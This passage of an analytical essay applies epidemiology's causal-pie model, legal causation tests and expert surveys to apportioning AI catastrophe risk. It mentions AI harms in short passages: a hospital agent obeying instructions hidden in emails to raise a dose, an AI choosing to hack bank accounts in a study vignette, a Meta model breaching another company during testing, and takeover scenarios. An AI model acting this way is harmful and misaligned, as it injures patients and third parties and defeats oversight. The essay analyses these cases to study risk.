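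These figures assume that the pies succeed or fail independently, which might not be true. In the case with two pies, both might depend on the same unknown, such as whether a society can recover from a large cyberattack, and they could then always succeed or fail together. If they did, the risk would be 50% with or without misalignment, and misalignment's excess fraction would again be 0%.

#### Would this catastrophe have happened anyway?

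Chance also changes what an excess fraction means. Beckers discusses an example by Gelman and Mikhaeil, in which a person plays Russian roulette with either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun, each holding one bullet. If 42 people play, we expect seven deaths with the six-chamber gun and six with the seven-chamber gun. By the usual formula, one death in seven is attributable to the choice of gun.

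But Gelman and Mikhaeil treat the two spins as independent, so six of the seven people who died would have survived with the other gun, and five of the 35 survivors would have died. The net saving is still one life. The formula still gives the correct reduction in risk, but it no longer gives the share of deaths that would not have happened, even though the six-chamber gun is worse for everyone. Someone choosing a policy needs the reduction in risk, but someone asking whether a particular catastrophe would have happened anyway may get only a probability. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) describes recent frameworks that no longer require such questions to have a unique answer.

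Epidemiologists have tests that use only disease rates to show that two causes sometimes work through the same pie. VanderWeele and Robins show that any data that pass these tests in the deterministic model still pass them when chance is involved. The insulation workers' death rates pass a test of this kind, since the rate for both exposures (602) exceeds the sum of the rates for smoking alone and asbestos alone (181). Someone who thinks chance plays a part in disease can therefore still conclude that smoking and asbestos sometimes act together.

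### Drawing a line through something continuous

In the traditional model, the outcome and all its components are yes-or-no events, as *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (2013) notes. But capability, misalignment and the weakness of safeguards all come in degrees.

Olsen admits that doses are awkward for the model. He can explain a dose that builds up over time, since someone who drives more miles has more chances to meet bad weather and a careless driver at the same moment. An AI system that runs for longer similarly has more chances to meet a lapse in its safeguards. Intensity is harder to explain, because if a higher dose raises the risk and a dose is either in the pie or not, the higher dose must belong to a different pie with different partners, which Olsen calls "not an attractive thought".

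Analysts can avoid the difficulty by drawing a line and calling everything above it "present". The fraction then depends on where they draw it. Suppose someone divides her 1,000 futures by how badly misaligned the most powerful AI systems are, with these invented figures:

| Degree of misalignment | Futures | Risk of catastrophe | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 2% | 10 |
| Slight | 300 | 10% | 30 |
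| Serious | 150 | 40% | 60 |
| Extreme | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 14% | 140 |

To calculate an excess fraction, an analyst assigns every future the average risk of the futures below the threshold. For simplicity, we assume that futures above and below the threshold differ in no other way that affects the risk.

| What counts as misaligned | Average risk below the line | Catastrophes at that risk | Excess fraction |
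|---|---|---|---|
| Slight or worse | 2% | 20 | 86% |
| Serious or worse | 5% | 50 | 64% |
| Extreme only | 10.5% | 105 | 25% |

Three people who shared all her beliefs could therefore report that misalignment accounts for 86%, 64% or 25% of the risk. Each figure answers a sensible question. Perfect alignment would remove 86% of the risk. Bringing extreme cases down to the mixture of milder ones, which may be all that a crude alignment technique can do, would remove 25%. But neither the percentage nor the word "misalignment" shows which question the speaker had in mind.

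Where to draw the line for one component can also depend on the others. Safeguards that would contain a modestly capable system may be useless against a far more capable one. Suppose engineers could score capability, misalignment and safeguards, and that a catastrophe happens whenever capability plus misalignment exceeds the strength of the safeguards. With capability at 6, misalignment at 3 and safeguards at 8, a catastrophe happens, because 9 is more than 8. Lowering capability or misalignment by one point, or raising the safeguards by one point, would prevent it.

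Here a misalignment score of 3 is enough. If capability were 5, misalignment would have to reach 4. An accurate diagram would need a separate pie for every such combination, and no single definition of "misaligned" would fit them all. Each factor is still critical to this catastrophe, but people could avert it without eliminating any of them.

### Poole's objection and the authors' reply

Gatto and Campbell's hypothetical study of liver cancer includes a woman who lacks the gene and develops the disease at the end of the fourth year. With the gene, she would have developed it at the end of the eighth, from hepatitis C and alcohol. Poole (2010), in *How many are affected?*, points out that lacking the gene raises her risk over six years but doesn't change her risk over two or twelve years. He accepts "causal redundancy" as a name for such cases but objects that it obscures how they depend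 on when an investigator starts and stops counting. He therefore wants explicit times for each component and for when each pie is completed.

Poole also objects that 200 adults go through twelve years of the study and none dies. Death is a competing event, one that prevents the outcome by happening first. He also finds the woman's history contradictory. She is supposed to have acquired every component of the second pie by year eight, four years after her cancer. If a complete pie produces the disease, she should have had a second cancer then, but she did not. Poole concludes that her second pie was never complete. If liver cancer can happen only once, he argues, the second pie must contain a component that is incompatible with one in the first, such as the absence of something the first pie requires.

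In *Author's response to Poole, C. Commentary*, Gatto, Campbell and Schwartz (2010) defended their simplifications by arguing that an assumption is legitimate if it could be true somewhere or if the argument still works when it is false. They said their assumption that there were no deaths met the second condition. They added that their example was, if anything, too favorable to epidemiologists, since more pies and more shared components would produce more redundancy. They rejected the assumption that redundancy never occurs, because they held that it always does and that ignoring it can change the conclusions.

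They are right that adding deaths to the study would not make redundancy disappear. But they treat the lack of recurrence as another simplification, which does not resolve the contradiction. Either the definition of a complete pie has to change, or the woman's second pie was incomplete. *Sufficient component cause simulations*, an article about teaching the model, still describes people who complete several sets of causes before anyone observes them.

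Human extinction can happen only once for a simpler reason, because every causal pie for it includes living people as a component and the first extinction removes them. If misuse kills everyone in 2032, the misalignment pie of 2038 is never complete. The earlier calculation requires only that this pie would have been complete without the misuse catastrophe. In the 100 futures with dated catastrophes, removing misuse still averts only 20 catastrophes by 2100 and delays 40.

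Removing misuse could avert a larger share of catastrophes if people survive the first one. An AI catastrophe might not cause extinction, and a society that lost billions of people in 2032 might still build a misaligned system by 2038. Counting both events in the 40 futures that were heading for two gives 140 catastrophes, 60 from misuse and 80 from misalignment. Removing misuse then averts 60 of the 140, or 43%, instead of 20 of 100. This assumes that the first catastrophe does nothing to slow the second, which is unlikely.

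Competing events outside AI also affect how much risk an intervention removes. Suppose there is an independent 10% chance that a nuclear war ends AI development before anyone builds highly capable AI. The total risk of AI catastrophe in the four-component example falls from 20% to 18%. Misalignment's fraction is still 60%, but solving alignment now removes only 10.8 percentage points of risk instead of 12. By the same arithmetic, preventing the war would raise the risk of an AI catastrophe by two percentage points.

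Poole suggests that researchers could also study when the outcome happens. In the liver-cancer study, the missing gene shortens the total cancer-free time of 100 people from 1,187 years to 1,167, a loss of 20 years, or 2.4 months per person. Researchers still cannot tell from this loss how many people the gene affected, because five people could each have lost four years, or three people nearly seven.

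### Components that change one another

In the models so far, misalignment, malicious groups and weak safeguards sometimes shared a cause, or one raised the probability of another. Olsen allows for this by stacking pies in layers, so that one completed pie becomes a component of the next. This works when the influence runs in one direction, but it works badly when a later event changes an earlier component, as can happen when people learn from accidents.

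Suppose there is a 50% chance of a small AI incident before any catastrophe is possible, and that such an incident would frighten companies and governments into better safeguards, reducing the probability of weak safeguards in the four-component example from 0.5 to 0.2. The total risk is 10.9% after an incident and 20% without one, or 15.4% on average. A testing programme that prevented every small incident and did nothing else would raise the total risk to 20%. On these numbers, small incidents have an excess fraction of about −30%.

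Amodei cited the attacks by OpenAI's agents when he called for a slower pace, which suggests that incidents can make at least some people more cautious. But a company might fix only the narrow flaw that caused an incident and then feel safer than it should. A causal pie with a slice labelled only "weak safeguards" doesn't show which reaction to expect.

Competition can weaken safeguards over time. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that hand decisions over to AI. Each firm that gives up oversight increases the pressure on the rest to do the same. Ending the competition early would keep the safeguards from weakening, but ending it after every firm had dismissed the people who checked its systems might achieve very little. Whether removing a component prevents the catastrophe can therefore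 depend on when it is removed.

Repairing one component can damage another. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state that taxes AI profits and distributes the money to people who have lost their jobs. The payments make up for lost wages, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends on their work or their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this state to those that live on oil revenue, which can often ignore their citizens.

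### A catastrophe without a date

Kulveit and colleagues fear an outcome they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well today largely because these institutions depend on people. Wages make up around 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending around 70%. Armies and police forces need recruits, who might refuse an order. If AI systems replaced people in most of these roles, voting and buying things would no longer give people much influence, and the institutions could drift away from what people want, even if no AI system plotted against anyone.

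Misaligned AI systems are therefore not a necessary cause here. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "misaligned economy", but they use "alignment" to mean how well any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what people want. They think aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the catastrophe.

It is hard to say when a causal pie for AI catastrophe would be complete. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the work of many agents, with no single defining event. It also mentions a version in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event sets off the catastrophe. That event would complete the pie, but in the version without one, an analyst has to choose the moment of completion.

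Suppose we could measure people's influence over their societies, and that it shrinks by 4% a year. A policy slows the decline to 3% a year. After 25 years, people have 36% of their original influence without the policy and 47% with it.

| Catastrophe means people keep less than | Without the policy | With the policy | Does the policy avert it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of their influence | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No |
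| 40% | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Yes |
| A third | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | There is nothing to avert |

The excess fraction of the faster decline is 0% in the first row, 100% in the second and undefined in the third, although the policy does the same amount of good in every row. For a catastrophe of this kind, reporting how much influence people keep and for how long would be more informative.

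One could instead date the catastrophe from when people can no longer reverse the decline. This is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, since they describe the loss as effectively irreversible. But recovering lost influence might become steadily harder, with no single year in which it became impossible. Even if there were such a year, people living through it could easily miss it.

The process may also stop on its own. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume, sometimes implicitly, uninterrupted progress in AI. If so, continued progress is itself a component cause, and the decline might stop if progress did.

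### Which results survive

Attributable fractions can still overlap when causes involve chance or degree. If a catastrophe requires both a misaligned system and weak safeguards, removing either one lowers its probability to zero, so each has an excess fraction of 100%. This holds whether the complete pie always produces the catastrophe or does so one time in ten. With graded components, a small improvement in either may be enough to avert the same catastrophe. There is still no reason to expect the fractions to sum to 100%. The fractions for the two unreliable pies, for instance, sum to 67%, although breaking both pies would have removed the whole risk.

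Precise percentages are unreliable because they depend on how each cause is defined and on the closing date. Changing the threshold for misalignment changed its fraction by 61 percentage points, and the gap between misalignment and malicious groups in the four-component example is only 20 points. A different definition of "misaligned" could therefore reverse their order. A fraction is still meaningful if its definition and closing date are stated, but there is little point in arguing over whether it is 60% or 65%.

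The pies can also change over time. Anyone drawing them in 2026 has to guess how companies, governments and AI systems will respond to one another for decades. A serious incident or a new law may change both the probabilities and the slices. Capable AI would remain a component of any AI catastrophe, but safeguards that belonged in the takeover pie for one generation of systems may make no difference to the next.

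## How the law treats causes that were sufficient only together

Unlike a forecaster who distrusts percentages, a court often can't leave them out, because a judge or jury has to decide who pays an injured person and how much. When several people contributed to the injury, courts first decide which of them caused it and then how to divide the cost.

### Two fires that merge

English and American courts usually begin with the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Any critical component of a case meets this test. If a catastrophe needed both a misaligned system and weak safeguards, a company's failure to align its system and a contractor's neglect of the safeguards would each count as a cause.

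Used alone, the test would make almost everyone a cause of almost everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* points out that England's defeat of the Spanish Armada probably required timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity. Courts therefore add a second requirement, proximate cause, which excludes causes whose link to the harm is too remote, freakish or coincidental.

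The but-for test also leaves out some obvious causes. In Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 1927, sparks from a locomotive started one fire and an unknown person apparently started another. The fires merged and burned the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so by the but-for test neither caused the loss. The court held the railway liable for all of it.

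Some lawyers defend the test by describing the harm in more detail. The property might have burned without the railway's fire, but it would not have burned "by two fires". Wright and Puppe (2016) reply in *Causation* that this method can make anything a cause. If we describe a victim's injury as "an injury to a person wearing a hat", the hat becomes necessary for the injury and so counts as a cause of it.

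Others define the harm partly by when it happened, so that a cause is whatever made it happen sooner. This would help if one fire arrived an hour before the other, but not if the fires merged on the way, and it gives the wrong answer when a cause delays the harm. In a much-discussed puzzle, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and another, who doesn't know about the poison, empties the canteen. The traveller dies of thirst, perhaps later than the poison would have killed him. The second enemy caused the death but did not make it happen sooner.

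### The NESS test

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré offered a better criterion in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. In 1985 the law professor Richard Wright developed it under the name NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition caused a harm if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* describes Hart and Honoré's version as largely identical to Wright's and adds that Wright also built on Mackie, whose INUS conditions have almost the same structure.

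In the causal-pie model, a NESS condition is any slice of a pie that was actually complete. Applied to the railway's fire, the test works like this:

1. List the conditions that existed: the railway's fire, the other fire, the property, oxygen, wind in the right direction, fuel along the path, and no rain or firefighters able to stop the flames.
2. Choose a set that was sufficient without the other fire. The railway's fire, the property, oxygen, wind, fuel and the lack of rain or firefighters will do.
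3. Take the railway's fire out of that set. What remains would not burn anything, so the railway's fire was necessary for the set to be sufficient, and it is a cause.

Applying the same steps to a set that leaves out the railway's fire shows that the other fire is also a cause. The NESS test differs from the but-for test in the second step. The but-for test removes the railway's fire but keeps everything else that existed, including the other fire, while the NESS test removes it only from a set that needs it to be sufficient.

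NESS also works when any two of three factors are enough. In the four-component example, 24 futures contain capable AI, misalignment, a malicious group and weak safeguards. None of the last three is necessary in those futures, because the other two would have been enough, and none is sufficient without a second. But misalignment is a necessary element of the sufficient set "capable AI, weak safeguards and misalignment", and the same reasoning applies to the other two. If all three were in place before anything went wrong, all three can be causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts impose liability in cases with this structure.

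### The poison and the axe

Pre-emption is harder. Wright and Puppe imagine a victim who drinks a lethal dose of poison that has no antidote, but before it kills her, someone cuts off her head with an axe. The axe killed her and the poison did not. Yet neither act passes the but-for test, unless we include the time of death, because if either were removed she would still have died from the other.

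Under the NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set), the axe blow correctly counts as a cause of the victim's death. The victim being alive, the blow that severed her head and the lack of anything to stop it were together sufficient for her death, and the other two conditions would not have been sufficient without the blow.

The poison also seems to pass the NESS test. A living victim, a lethal dose and the lack of an antidote together guarantee that she will be dead within hours, and they would not guarantee it without the dose. Richard Fumerton and Ken Kress make this kind of objection in *Causation and the Law* (2001). They argue that NESS cannot explain every case of pre-emption if "sufficient" only means that the laws of nature guarantee the result. The obvious repair is to require the set to be *causally* sufficient, but then the definition of a cause relies on the idea of causing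 that it was supposed to explain.

Wright answers that a set is causally sufficient only if every condition in the relevant causal law was actually met. Death by poisoning requires the poison to act on a living victim until vital functions stop. The axe killed the victim before that process finished, so the poison's set was never complete. Every condition for death by beheading was met. Poole argued similarly that the woman in the liver-cancer study never completed her second pie. A fire that arrives after a house has burned down is likewise not a cause of its destruction, because the fire's set lacks a house to burn.

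This answer is good enough for a court, because a pathologist can find out how far the poison had progressed without first deciding what killed the victim. It is less satisfying as philosophy, because it explains causes in terms of causal laws without explaining what distinguishes a causal law from a mere regularity. The same difficulty arose in the Manchester hooters example.

Fumerton and Kress also object that NESS, like Rothman's original model, assumes a world without chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when nobody can prove what would have happened without the defendant's act, some courts effectively ask whether the harm would have been just as likely without it.

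Courts have not settled on one test. In Burrage v. United States (2014), a man died after taking several drugs, including heroin that Burrage sold him, and the experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. The US Supreme Court required but-for causation and overturned Burrage's conviction for supplying heroin that caused a death. Wright and Puppe think this decision wrongly denied causation. Many other courts accept a cause that was either necessary or sufficient on its own. Some ask whether it was a "substantial factor", which Wright and Puppe consider a label for a conclusion already reached.

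### From who to how much

The NESS test only classifies conditions as causes or non-causes. If the railway's fire was ten times the size of the other one, both are still causes, and the test's three steps give no percentage for either. Wright does not claim that they do, and Wright (2021), *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, separates the question of natural causation from the questions of legal responsibility and ultimate liability.

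The traditional rule also avoids percentages. Under joint and several liability, wrongdoers who together cause a single indivisible harm are each liable for all of it. The injured person may collect the full amount from any of them, but only once. Those who pay can then seek contributions from the others. Like excess fractions, these liabilities can add up to several hundred per cent of the harm.

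When courts do divide liability, they mostly compare degrees of fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that American tort law also lists "strength of causal connection" as a factor. Rothman's pies have no equivalent of strength within a single case. A court could define the phrase as, for example, how much each act raised the risk, but another court could reasonably define it differently.

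### Three smokers who worked with asbestos

Courts in New Jersey, England and Australia have each decided a case about a man who smoked, worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer. The asbestos defendants paid 30% of the damages for the cancer in New Jersey, 80% in England and nothing in Australia.

In Dafler v. Raymark Industries, a New Jersey jury attributed 70% of a former shipyard worker's lung cancer to smoking and 30% to asbestos. The appeal court upheld the division in 1992, and the state's supreme court affirmed the next year. New Jersey courts may divide a single harm between causes if there is a reasonable basis for working out what each contributed. The appeal court found that basis in expert testimony that asbestos multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about five, smoking by about ten and the two together by about fifty. Dividing the harm in the ratio of five to ten would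 assign 33% to asbestos and 67% to smoking, which is close to the jury's figures.

But that ratio leaves out the fifty. Take 50 lung cancers among men with both exposures. If the calculation used for the insulation workers holds here, 1 of the 50 needed neither exposure, 4 needed only asbestos, 9 needed only smoking and 36 needed both. Without asbestos, 40 of the 50 men would not have had the cancer, so its excess fraction is 80%. Under the rule that Greenland and Robins propose for dividing compensation, the asbestos company's share is

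8% + P × 72%

where P is the proportion of the joint cases charged to the company. The jury's 30% corresponds to a P of about 31%. Any share between 8% and 80% would fit the same medical evidence equally well, so the evidence did not determine the 30%.

In Badger v. Ministry of Defence (2005), both sides accepted that asbestos and smoking had contributed to the cancer that killed a man whom the Ministry had exposed to asbestos at work. The English judge reduced the damages by 20% for contributory negligence, the rule that people who are partly to blame for their own injury receive less, because Badger had gone on smoking after the dangers were widely known and doctors had warned him. The 80% left to the Ministry reflects a judgement about fault, and the judge did not try to divide the cancer itself between asbestos and smoking. A man who had stopped smoking before anyone could blame him for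 it might have received full damages, even if his smoking had done just as much to cause the cancer.

In Amaca v. Ellis (2010), the High Court of Australia ruled against the estate of Paul Cotton, who had smoked 15 to 20 cigarettes a day for more than 26 years and had breathed asbestos in two jobs. The estate had to show that asbestos, alone or together with smoking, was more likely than not a cause of his lung cancer. The experts' highest estimate of that probability was 23%. The judges accepted that asbestos can cause lung cancer, but not that it probably caused Cotton's. They therefore never reached the question of dividing damages between the two causes, though the estate could have recovered full damages if the probability had been 51%.

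### Greenland's warning about a relative risk of 2

Courts often get such probabilities from epidemiology. If an exposure doubles the risk of a disease, half of the cases among exposed people are excess cases:

(2 − 1) / 2 = 50%

Some American courts have concluded that a claimant needs a relative risk above 2 to show that the exposure probably caused the disease. In 1999 Sander Greenland warned in the *American Journal of Public Health* that this is a mistake. The relative risk gives the excess fraction, but the probability that the exposure caused a given person's disease corresponds to the etiologic fraction, which can be much higher.

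An exposure can also hasten cases that would have happened anyway, as the radiation may have done among the soldiers at the nuclear test. A relative risk of 2 therefore shows only that the probability of causation is between 50% and 100%, unless researchers know more about how the disease develops.

A relative risk below 2 therefore doesn't show that causation is improbable. Among those soldiers the relative risk was only 24/18, or 1.33, yet the radiation might have hastened all 24 leukaemias. The 23% in Cotton's case corresponds to a relative risk of about 1.3. If the experts obtained it from an excess fraction, as people usually do, it was a minimum for the probability that asbestos caused his cancer. The figure alone then could not show that this probability was below one half, though it doesn't prove that asbestos was the cause.

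A relative risk is also an average, so Cotton may have been more or less susceptible than the people in the studies, and his tumour could not show which. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, writes that there is usually no objective way to tell what caused the outcome in a single case, and gives as an exception a bullet that experts can match to a particular gun. The cause of an AI harm may sometimes be traceable in a similar way, because computer systems can record the instructions they receive and the actions they take.

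### Developer, user, attacker and tester

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks by itself, to manage its prescriptions. The developer sold the agent with a flaw that makes it obey instructions hidden in the emails it reads. The developer had paid a contractor to test for this kind of flaw, but the contractor skipped the test. The hospital let the agent change doses without a nurse's approval. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, the agent raises a dose, and a patient suffers kidney failure.

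The flaw, the missing approval and the attack were each critical. The skipped test was also critical if the developer would have used the result to fix the flaw. In that case there were four critical components, and their attributable fractions sum to 400%.

If the developer would have ignored the report, the contractor can argue that the test would have changed nothing. Fumerton and Kress cite a similar puzzle by David Fischer, in which a mechanic fails to repair a car's brakes and the driver never presses them. Each omission was enough to keep the car from stopping, so neither was necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts mostly impose no liability when omissions overdetermine a harm, although they do when actions overdetermine it, as with the fires. The contractor might therefore escape liability because its client was careless, but the developer would still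 be liable for selling a flawed product.

In August 2026, after one of Meta's models breached another company during a test, Meta blamed a partner's misconfiguration. Such an explanation can be true without clearing the developer, because a breach may require both a faulty test environment and a model that attacks whatever it can reach.

#### When someone else acts later

If the patient sues for negligence in a common-law country, the developer will probably argue that the attacker broke the chain of causation. A later human act can do this if the person acted voluntarily, intended the harm and was responsible for their own conduct. The attacker meets all these conditions. But Wright and Puppe describe this limit on liability as applying to highly unexpected interventions, and anyone who sells an agent that reads emails should expect some to be hostile.

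A developer or user might argue that the AI itself broke the chain of causation. The traditional rule concerns responsible human beings, and no court is likely to treat a current AI system as one. Since January 2026, a California statute has also barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that it acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation or point to someone else's fault.

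The European Union has a stricter rule for developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must presume the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption.

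Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. The patient could therefore recover full compensation from the developer, even though the attacker and the hospital were also causes. The developer could then try to recover part of it from them under national law. This matches the flaw's excess fraction of 100%, although the directive is meant to protect consumers, not to measure causation.

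A court may reduce the manufacturer's liability if the injured person was at fault, as in Badger, where the other cause was the claimant's own smoking. The asbestos cases are therefore a poor guide to AI harms in which the other cause is an attacker. If a court assigned 60% of a patient's harm to the attacker, the patient would probably never recover that share, because people who break into hospital systems are seldom found. Many American states have limited joint and several liability, so patients there may bear this loss.

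The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, and it would not normally apply to the testing contractor, who sold neither the product nor a part of it. A claim against the contractor or the hospital would fall under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed separate rules to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

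These rules can make companies more careful only while there are courts to enforce them. After a catastrophe that killed or permanently disempowered everyone, nobody could sue. Liability for smaller harms might still help to prevent such a catastrophe, because some of the safeguards that would protect the patient would also remove a component from the causal pies for takeover and misuse.

### How people rate the causes of an AI crime

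Where juries assign percentages, ordinary intuitions about causes affect how much people pay. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested those intuitions on people in Britain and the United States. In the first study, 50 participants read about a man who asks an AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated how much the AI and the man were each a cause, on separate scales from 0 to 100. The averages were 80 for the AI and 42 for the man.

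Participants could have given both parties the maximum rating, and the averages sum to 122, so these ratings shouldn't be converted into shares of 66% and 34%. They aren't excess fractions either. Asked how likely the hack would have been without each party, participants gave averages of 16 without the AI and 38 without the user. If we read those answers as probabilities, the user had a 62% chance of being critical to the hack, well above his causal rating of 42.

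The ratings depended heavily on who chose the crime. In the second study, when the user told the AI to hack the bank, his average rating was 82 and the AI's was 62. When the AI chose the method, its average was about 80 and the user's was 51. The ratings changed little more when the AI also chose the goal. By the but-for test, the user was a cause in every version. Even when he asked for nothing and the AI chose the goal, his remark that he wanted money for a political campaign prompted it to act.

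Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Participants now rated the person as more of a cause than the AI, whether the AI had told him to hack the bank or only to make money. When the instruction was to hack the bank, then, the human got the higher rating in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as less free to refuse.

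The fourth study added a developer, who had either seen in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway or skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer about as highly as the user when the user ordered the hack, and about as highly as the AI when the AI chose it. Adding the developer lowered ratings of the user but hardly changed ratings of the AI.

In the last study, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the method, the average rating was 78 for the tool, 69 for the model and only 25 for the user, about half of the 51 he received when the AI was a single system. His request was the same in both stories, and the crime depended on it just as much, so its excess fraction would not have changed.

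Carro and Lagnado connect this fall to earlier findings that people hold each party less responsible when several of them overdetermine an outcome. But the model and the tool were not redundant, since one planned the hack and the other carried it out. Participants may instead have divided responsibility among more parties. If jurors do the same, a lawyer could reduce the percentage they assign to a user by describing the AI as two programs, without disputing any of the facts.

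## Reading expert surveys that split AI catastrophe risk among scenarios

In some surveys, AI researchers divide the risk of an AI catastrophe among several scenarios by giving each a percentage. Survey designers have rarely asked for the excess fraction, which is the share of the risk we would remove by solving the problem behind a scenario. People nonetheless quote the percentages as if they were excess fractions.

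### Five scenarios and "other"

In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them answered. A summary was published in 2021. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the full paper, the median respondent put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, and answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and then give probabilities for five scenarios and for "other scenarios".

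| Scenario | What happens | Limits on what counts |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world | None |
| Influence-seeking | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence | None |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence | Excludes cases where superintelligence or influence-seeking also occurs |
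| War | A war between humans, made worse by AI, causes the catastrophe | Deliberate human acts are the proximate cause, and there would have been no catastrophe without developments in AI |
| Misuse | People intentionally use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe | Excludes wars that would not have occurred without developments in AI |

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other".

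The definition of war combines two legal concepts. AI must be a but-for cause of the war, and the proximate cause must be a deliberate human act, such as launching nuclear weapons. As with Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe, this makes AI's excess fraction 100% among the wars that meet the definition.

The exclusions stop respondents from counting one catastrophe twice, but they also lower some percentages. If people slowly lose influence to systems with easy-to-measure goals, and an influence-seeking system then takes over the weakened society, respondents should count the catastrophe under influence-seeking. Someone who thinks easy-to-measure goals contribute to most catastrophes could therefore correctly give the easy-to-measure goals scenario only 10%.

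The definitions of the misuse and superintelligence scenarios don't exclude each other. If terrorists deliberately released a hostile system that took over the world, both descriptions would fit. Carlier and his colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios were not cleanly exclusive. In the four-component example, misuse's share could move from 28% to 52% depending on how such mixed cases are counted.

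#### Why the medians don't sum to 100%

The six medians sum to at most 82.5%, which can happen even if every respondent's answers sum to 100%. Suppose three people divide the risk among three scenarios, each giving 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two. Every scenario then has a median of 10%, so the medians sum to 30%.

In the survey, the medians for the three scenarios with misaligned AI (superintelligence, influence-seeking and easy-to-measure goals) sum to at most 37.5%, but the median respondent gave the three a combined probability of 50%. Means are safer to add, because they sum to 100% if everyone answers every question and each person's answers sum to 100%. Adding means was doubtful here too, because Carlier and his colleagues had asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

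The similar medians don't show that respondents considered the scenarios about equally likely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. Carlier and his colleagues saw this disagreement as the main result.

#### Catastrophes from too little AI

Carlier and his colleagues defined an AI catastrophe as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader commenting on their summary pointed out that this definition would include a nuclear war that destroyed civilisation in 2050 before anyone had built AGI, provided that an aligned AGI would have prevented the war. They replied that they had meant to include such cases, but conceded that they should have explained this and that it was unclear whether respondents had read the question that way. One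 respondent remembered being unsure about this.

Another reader objected to combining too much AI and too little AI in one question. In the causal-pie model, the absence of AGI is a component cause of the nuclear war. Restricting AI could not avert this war, so if it counts as an AI catastrophe, capable AI is no longer a necessary cause of AI catastrophe.

The authors also said that they wanted to know what respondents thought would go wrong and were not asking about interventions. Their percentages are therefore shares of scenarios given a particular label, and using them as excess fractions goes beyond what the authors claimed.

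### Two questions about the same danger

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. He asked how likely each of two causes was to make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been.

| Reason for the loss | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity does too little technical AI safety research | 20% | about 30% |
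| AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | about 40% |

Bensinger's question about research asked respondents to compare our world with one as similar as possible, except that civilisation had made a huge effort, for instance by having ten thousand top researchers work on safety for the equivalent of 200 years before AGI arrived. The answer is the amount by which the risk would fall, which is a contribution in Ord's sense. Dividing it by the total risk would give an excess fraction for the shortage of research, but Bensinger didn't ask for the total.

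He did not describe a comparison world for the question about intentions, and one respondent asked which worlds to compare. Without a comparison, the question only asks people to label bad futures.

Respondents' two answers could be far apart, and some explained why in comments. One person gave 20% for research and 90% for intentions because they considered technical research necessary but far from sufficient. Another gave 10% and 12% because developers might ignore the research's recommendations. A few gave research the higher number. One of them thought an effort on that scale might also fix failures of coordination, which have nothing to do with whether AI systems follow instructions.

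A respondent who accepted the numbers in the four-component example and thought a huge research effort would cut the chance of misalignment from 30% to 10% would answer 8% for research. She would answer 12% for intentions if she imagined aligning every system, or 14.4% if she counted every catastrophe involving a misaligned system.

Carlier and his colleagues had asked the opposite question about effort. When respondents assumed that nobody makes a directed effort to prevent a catastrophe, their median estimate of the risk rose to about 25%.

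### How wording changes the total

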